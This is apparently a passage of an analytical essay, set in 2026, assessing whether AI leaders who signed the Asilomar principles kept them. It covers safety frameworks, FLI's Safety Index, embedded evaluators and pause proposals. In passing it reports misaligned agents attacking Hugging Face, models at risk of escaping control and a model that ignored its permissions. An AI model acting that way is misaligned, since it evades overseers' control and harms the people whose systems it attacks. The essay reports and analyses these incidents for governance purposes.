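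Later, in September, Microsoft opened a consultation on a draft code of conduct for these models, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Tom's Guide's *If this is how AI is developed* reports that the draft's main points include putting people before AI and not rushing to build a superintelligence that could get around Microsoft's safeguards. In an essay published around the same time, Suleyman wrote that Microsoft would "happily trade some autonomy for control".

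Asking for public comment on a draft is in line with principle 4. But the code is for Microsoft's own MAI models, and the company also hosts models from xAI, Meta and others, so customers may still be able to get a model from Microsoft that Suleyman would consider too autonomous.

Microsoft's conduct under the humanist policy partly follows principle 21. The company has stated a condition for stopping and has a safety framework, but the framework and its revision did poorly in the studies by Stelling and colleagues and by Zhu. Suleyman is responsible for the MAI models and their late code. The framework covers the whole company, so he shares the blame for its weaknesses with Microsoft's senior management.

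### Sutskever's promise to release nothing else

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he voted to dismiss Altman, and announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The Associated Press's *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* reported that SSI's business model was supposed to insulate safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever told Bloomberg, as quoted by GZERO Media, that the first product would be the safe superintelligence and that the company would "not do anything else up until then". He used "safe" to mean something like nuclear safety rather than moderating offensive content.

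A company that sells chatbots has to keep up with its competitors, which is one of the main reasons for the corner-cutting that principle 5 is meant to prevent. SSI planned to avoid this pressure by staying out of the market. This does only part of what principle 5 asks, because the principle calls for developers to cooperate actively and SSI's plan avoids the other developers.

SSI also says on its home page that it will advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". It doesn't explain how to measure whether safety is ahead. In a Reuters interview that September, Sutskever compared the company's research to climbing a mountain and said that "the most important superintelligence safety work will take place" once it reached the top (The Star, *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup*, 2024). It is hard to see how safety can always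 remain ahead if the most important safety work comes after that point.

SSI has raised billions of dollars although little is known about its plans. Transformer's *Ilya Sutskever is betting on very cheap superintelligence* questioned at the outset whether it had a business plan, and Fortune (2025) noted that little was known about the company beyond its aim. SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its founding and $2 billion more in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment of undisclosed size and said that access to its new chips would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) gives a reported figure of $5 billion. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist for a total of $8 billion raised, while Globes'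 *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* puts the total at $7 billion. Sutskever said in 2025 that SSI had already raised $3 billion, which, added to NVIDIA's reported $5 billion, supports the higher figure.

Sutskever also refused Meta's offer to buy SSI in 2025, though Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta. Selling would have made Sutskever very rich and ended the plan, so his refusal is good evidence that he was committed to it.

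### A change of mind

By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure of SSI's plan to go straight to superintelligence. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether that was still the plan, he answered "Maybe." He said it might change because superintelligence could take a long time (he guessed 5 to 20 years for AI that learns as well as a person) and because it could be valuable for the world to see the most powerful AI in use.

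The second reason is safety. Sutskever said that even people who work on AI can't really imagine how powerful it will become, and that governments and companies will take the danger seriously only when they see it. He now put more weight on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance". Patel added that engineers have made aeroplanes and software safer mainly by using them and correcting the failures, not just by thinking about safety beforehand. Sutskever replied that even a company that went straight to superintelligence would still release it gradually. This answers only part of Patel's point, because people would still get no practice with weaker systems first.

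OpenAI has argued for gradual release for years, so Sutskever had moved partly back towards the position of the company he left. None of the 23 principles requires a developer to withhold its products, and changing a plan for a good reason doesn't breach any of them. But outsiders can no longer tell from the 2024 promise what SSI will do.

SSI's official description didn't change. In its July 2026 announcement, NVIDIA still called the company a "straight-shot" laboratory with one product. In early August, the investor Gavin Baker said that SSI planned to release its first model that month, and Globes reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Researchers hinted on social media, without naming SSI, that they had tried the model. None of this confirms a release, and Singh mentions no SSI product in the October account. If investors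 did influence the reported plan to release a model, SSI was less insulated from commercial pressure than it had claimed.

Sutskever told Patel that companies should build AI that cares about all sentient life, and that this may be easier than making it care about people alone "because the AI itself will be sentient." Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, with humans a very small minority. Sutskever conceded that care for all sentient life might not be the best goal, and suggested that some limit on the power of the strongest systems would help.

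Suleyman holds almost the opposite view to Sutskever. In September 2026 he called AI systems "internally hollow" and warned that training them to think they might be conscious, as he accused Anthropic of doing, would be disastrous for people. Both men signed principle 23, under which superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and all humanity. Suleyman's goal fits that text better, because an AI that weighs human interests against those of trillions of machines isn't obviously working for humanity, though Sutskever could argue that concern for sentient life is also a widely shared ideal.

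### How to check a laboratory that publishes almost nothing

SSI published no research results in its first two years, and for most of that time its website had little more than a mission statement and a call for job applicants, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Ilya新模型要来了？*, 2026). This is unusual even among new research companies. Singh reports that The Economist found slightly more than half of 29 such laboratories had published code.

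Some of this secrecy may be justified. If Sutskever has found a much better way to train AI, publishing it could help careless competitors. He had said since 2016 that the science should become less open as AI grew more powerful, and he told Patel that "circumstances" made it hard to discuss one of his ideas in detail. But SSI could keep its methods secret and still tell people how it manages the risks, by publishing the capabilities it tests for, the results that would make it stop and the measures it takes against theft.

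SSI could also give independent safety researchers access to its research under a confidentiality agreement, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood after the Hugging Face attack. NVIDIA says it invested in SSI after "rare access into the company's closely guarded research", which shows that this kind of access is possible. But a supplier deciding whether to invest asks different questions from a safety evaluator, so NVIDIA's approval is not evidence that the research is safe.

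The law doesn't fill the gap, because most of California's SB 53 applies only to companies with large revenues, and SSI had none in 2025. Under its original plan, SSI would have no revenue until it had built a superintelligence, so it could avoid most of the law's rules until then.

SSI's silence goes against principle 4. The principle allows a developer to keep some secrets, but SSI has published no research results or detailed safety policy in two years, so other developers have nothing to examine. Sutskever co-founded the company and has been its chief executive since Gross left, so he is mostly responsible. The verdict under principle 21 is "impossible to judge", because SSI may be taking great care or very little.

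### Signatories at IBM and Apple

IBM's one notable act in its favour came in June 2020, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the US Congress that the company had stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition software and opposed using such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. This was in line with principle 13, which says that using AI on personal data must not unreasonably curtail people's liberty. IBM gave up little business, and The Verge reported in 2023 that the company had since signed a contract worth about $70 million for a British government biometrics system that included facial recognition. IBM replied that the system was not for mass surveillance, which may be true but makes "general-purpose" an important qualification. Francesca Rossi, who signed the principles, was a leader of IBM's work on AI ethics at the time, but Krishna made the announcement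 and her part in the decision isn't clear. There is even less to judge at Apple, because Tom Gruber retired in 2018, the year after he signed.

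## Whether signing made a difference

Leaders who never signed the principles might have done the same things as the signatories, in which case signing made no difference. The most useful comparison is with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended the Asilomar conference but isn't on the displayed list of signatories and isn't known to have signed elsewhere. A fair comparison also needs a measure that covers every company, and the broadest available measure comes from the organisation that wrote the principles.

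### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using company documents, press reports and a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. The "Current harms" domain covers scores on safety benchmarks, past incidents and military work. The "Existential safety" domain covers plans and research for controlling AI that is at least as capable as people.

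Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew well and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. FLI converted the letters into numbers (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and averaged the domain scores to get an overall score.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
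|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
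| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades are evidently rounded down, so they exaggerate some small differences. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. In the previous edition, OpenAI had a C+ and xAI had a D.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is not a neutral publisher. It campaigns for AI companies to slow down, and it describes itself on its website as best known for developing the Asilomar principles. On two of the 37 indicators, companies get credit for cooperating with FLI, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. One of the seven graders, Stuart Russell, signed both the principles and the 2023 pause letter. Using outside graders limits FLI's influence on the results, but FLI chose the graders and assembled the evidence.

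The five companies that answered the survey all scored higher than the four that didn't. Those four may have been less careful, or they may just have given the graders less information to give credit for. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* adds that Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, thought FLI's method didn't suit its approach. Mistral has a point, since a company can't monitor a model that runs on somebody else's computer, but Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models and scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

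OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each had a signatory in charge when FLI collected evidence for its Index. Their scores average 1.65, against 1.09 for the other six companies. This advantage disappears among American-owned companies, because the other two, Anthropic and Meta, average 1.99. Scores for the three signatories' companies also range from 0.65 to 2.28, a much wider gap than the one between the groups' averages. The Index doesn't cover Microsoft or Safe Superintelligence, where Suleyman and Sutskever now work.

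### Anthropic's record

Anthropic had the best overall grade, but it has retreated from its promises much as the signatories' companies have. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

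Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Index's graders accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" on pausing. Only two of those four companies had a signatory in charge.

None of the 23 principles requires a pause, so dropping the pledge would not have breached any of them even if Amodei had signed. Principle 21 requires planning in proportion to the expected impact of AI's risks, but Anthropic made part of its plan depend on how far its competitors lagged behind it. Its framework, like Google's and OpenAI's, is therefore partly in line with that principle.

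Anthropic did better on weapons than OpenAI, Google and xAI. It gave up its Pentagon contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while the other three accepted terms that allowed any lawful use. Amodei's refusal was in line with principle 18, though he is not known to have signed the principles.

The military used Anthropic's technology in war despite the refusal. The Future of Life Institute describes an American strike in the campaign against Iran that reportedly killed about 120 children. When an interviewer pressed Amodei on Anthropic's possible role, he admitted he didn't know how the military had used the system. He said the use had not crossed the company's limits because a person made the final decision. Principle 18 sets the same limit, but his answer shows that Anthropic, like Google, could not find out what the military was doing with its models.

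### Calls to slow down in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, FLI called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Harrison Dupré reports in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* that Altman, Musk, Suleyman and Amodei did not sign. Two Asilomar signatories who did sign, Yoshua Bengio and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, did not have businesses developing superintelligence.

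Declining to sign FLI's call did not breach principle 23, which concerns whom superintelligence should serve, not whether anyone may build it. But the refusals show how much a leader's position can affect what they sign. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter when he had no model of his own, and by 2025 he had xAI. Suleyman announced Microsoft's superintelligence team about two weeks after FLI's call.

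By the summer of 2026, several leaders were more willing to talk about slowing down. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and that Hassabis had said he would support a pause. All of this support depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under identical, verifiable terms. The proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. Hassabis later called for a US-led body that would independently test the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* (2026).

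The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They included Amodei, Dragan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The website initially displays only 20 names, so a leader's absence from those 20 is not evidence that they refused to sign.

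The employees' statement did not commit its signatories to slow down, because its only request was to the government. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei went further than the employees' statement, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent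 botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
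3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He committed Anthropic to only the first step, regardless of what its competitors did. He also stressed that pacing did not mean halting training, so the essay's demand was weaker than the 2023 letter's.

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. The next day he wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was also a major customer of Musk's data centres, as IBTimes Australia's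 *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes.

Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but the details still needed work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. He linked it to Google DeepMind's proposal for a standards body. Mark Zuckerberg, who isn't on the displayed list, implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

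Hassabis no longer ran Google DeepMind by then. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over from him in August. Hassabis became the laboratory's chair and is also Alphabet's chief scientist. Google DeepMind's conduct since August, including the careful release of Gemini 4 Argon, is therefore harder to attribute to him, and his endorsement is a weaker guide to what Google will do. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times in November that "being at the frontier is priority zero", although he said people would still oversee AI's role in building new models.

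At a conference in Dublin in October, Hassabis called the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots". He wanted an international certification process that could change quickly as the risks changed, according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*. At the same event, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who is not known to have signed the principles, said more bluntly that safety laws were urgently needed and that the industry should get over its "allergy" to regulation.

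### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Zuckerberg stressed at the signing the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

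The accord is more specific than the Asilomar principles, which don't require anyone to hire an auditor. It also applies to companies, whereas only individuals signed the principles. But like the principles, it has no penalties and no agency to supervise compliance. It doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI or specify what an auditor must test.

The six companies agreed on dates later, at a meeting on 3 December. They agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also agreed to put minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for the board committees to meet by then. A government task force announced on 4 October was due to report within 120 days, by the beginning of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces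 AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In early December it was too soon to tell whether the companies would keep to the accord.

### Who had let evaluators in by December

Amodei kept his promise within five weeks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data. METR can also say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the redactions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need the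 company's permission to publish.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement with bank supervision, but large banks have teams of resident examiners. Krell still preferred the arrangement to having no evaluators. He was right to, because a laboratory's own staff missed weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

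OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors followed on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed them but argued they fell short of what Altman had promised in September. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Another, Goodfire, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked much like contract work.

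The agreements partly fulfil Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz is right about the wording, since "employee-like access" means more than access to whatever each assessment needs. OpenAI also presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning the pledge. But it called them a first phase, and under the Apollo agreement it can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

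Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this kind of access matters. Outside evaluators used to test the final version of a model shortly before release, but the Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development, too early for such a test to catch. Apollo was about to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in making this argument, but the order of events supports the argument.

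| Leader | On the displayed list? | Specific promise in September 2026 | Known result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Yes | Independent evaluators with employee-like access | Four assessors with narrower access |
| Musk | Yes | None | No known embedded evaluators |
| Hassabis | Yes | None | No known embedded evaluators |
| Amodei | No | Embedded evaluators, whatever competitors did | Six METR employees with access close to that of staff |
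| Zuckerberg | No | None | No known embedded evaluators |

The leader with the best record in the table is not known to have signed the principles, while the leader with the second-best record did sign. Both had embarrassing security incidents that year, while Musk had not disclosed a comparable one. These incidents may explain the two leaders' promises better than whether they signed in 2017, though Google and Meta also had incidents and promised less.

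### "Better us than someone careless"

Leaders have often justified building AI they consider dangerous by saying that it is better for careful people to be in front. Amodei describes Anthropic as a "middle way" between not building the technology, which might leave it to authoritarian governments, and building it recklessly. Musk founded xAI because he didn't trust OpenAI or Google, and OpenAI's founders had worried about DeepMind. The argument needs four premises:

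1. Somebody will build very powerful AI even if this company doesn't.
2. Companies at the front influence how the others build it.
3. This company is more careful than whoever would take its place.
4. By taking part, it doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel out the benefit.

The first premise is plausible, given how many companies are trying. The second has some support, because Altman matched Amodei's pledge within a day. But influence can also lower standards, and four leading companies have weakened their commitments to pause.

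The third premise can't be true of everyone who relies on it. Anthropic has the best claim to it, since it came first in the Index. But a company can be more careful than xAI or Mistral and still not be careful enough, and Anthropic got only a D+ for existential safety, the subject that worries Amodei most.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Each founder who distrusted the existing companies added another competitor, and Amodei now writes that commercial incentives can make AI's risks "more acute". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about the incentives but questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could protect that lead, and Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that it requires no commercial sacrifice. His commercial interest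 is a good reason for somebody else to set the pace, although it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### "One company stopping achieves nothing"

Pichai and Hassabis gave versions of this defence in 2023, arguing that competitors would carry on, so the danger from AI would remain while the company that stopped lost its influence. Both premises are reasonable for a long halt in all development, but much less convincing for a short pause to repair a company's own safeguards. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 made its own models less likely to escape, and that benefit didn't depend on what Google did.

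The defence also doesn't explain why companies haven't made more precise conditional offers to pause. A leader who fears stopping alone could name the competitors that would also have to stop, the capability that would trigger the pause and the organisation that would check compliance. Such an offer wouldn't bind the company until the others accepted it, and if they refused, their refusal would be visible.

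Some leaders reply that the law is an obstacle. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility, because competitors who agree to make less of a product usually look like a cartel. This is a serious obstacle to Amodei's second step, but not to his first, since any company can invite evaluators in by itself. It also does not stop companies from asking governments to impose a pause by law, as FLI proposed in 2023.

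### "They were only aspirations"

The text supports this defence better than it supports the others. Most of the principles describe outcomes without assigning anyone a duty, and FLI hoped they would provide "aspirational goals". If signatories promised only to aim for these outcomes, they did not break that promise by falling short.

But even if the principles are only aspirations, a company that removes a safeguard is moving away from them and owes people a reason, whereas one that hasn't yet made its systems verifiably safe may still be trying. Principle 21 also uses the word "must", though the rest of its wording is vague. If the signatures were too vague to count against the signatories, they are also too vague to count as evidence of responsibility, and politicians should stop citing them as such.

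The defence doesn't apply to companies' later, more specific commitments, such as OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power and xAI's numerical limits, because these were not aspirations.

### "Circumstances have changed"

A promise can reasonably lapse if the facts behind it no longer hold and a new policy suits the new facts better. The first condition is easily met here. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Competition has also become much fiercer since 2017.

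The Asilomar principles already allow for changing circumstances, because principles 20 and 21 say that care should increase with the stakes. More capable AI is therefore a reason for stronger safeguards and can't by itself justify weaker ones. Competition is a more relevant excuse, but principle 5 was meant to stop competition from lowering safety standards, so a leader who signed in 2017 had been warned about it.

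Amodei argues that changed circumstances call for more caution. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. This is a good reply to anyone who wanted a pause only for technical research, but FLI's letter also asked for shared safety protocols and outside auditors, neither of which required a more powerful model. Companies could have spent 2023 working out how to give evaluators access, instead of negotiating the terms after the Hugging Face attack.

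In February, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause. Seven months later, Amodei was arguing that safety work needed more time to catch up. He says the acceleration began around the summer, so he may have changed his mind for that reason. But a pledge to pause is useful because a company makes it before knowing when it will need to pause.

### Why the comparison can't show cause and effect

There are too few companies to separate the effect of signing from the effects of other differences between them. The Index has three companies led by signatories, and leaving out the Chinese and French companies was enough to reverse the result. Moving one company from one group to the other can change the result as much. Anthropic is the strongest comparison, but Amodei may have signed without FLI displaying his name. If his name is on the full list, the main comparison is no longer valid.

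Signatories were also self-selected, since people who already worried about AI were more likely to accept an invitation to Asilomar and to sign. Their later caution may come from that earlier concern. Amodei shared that background, since he took part in the conference and could vote on the drafts. At most, comparing him with Hassabis tests the effect of signing, not the effect of the discussions or the principles.

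Commercial pressure affects signers and non-signers alike and can hide any effect of signing. Leaders in both groups need investors, customers and staff, and they watch one another. Google and OpenAI both have rules that let them take a competitor's weaker safeguards into account, and Altman's pledge on evaluators was a response to Amodei's. If one company changes its policy because another did, the two are not independent cases. Laws such as California's SB 53 also push companies towards similar safety documents. When a company has both commercial and principled reasons for a decision, as OpenAI did when it withheld a model that ignored its permissions, observers can't tell from the decision which of them mattered.

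No known document from the time shows a leader relying on the principles to make a decision that required a sacrifice. Such a record, for example an email turning down a contract because of principle 18 or board minutes citing principle 5, would be better evidence than any of these comparisons. The nearest thing is Kurzweil's reply to the pause letter, in which he mentioned his part in creating the principles while explaining why he wouldn't support a pause.
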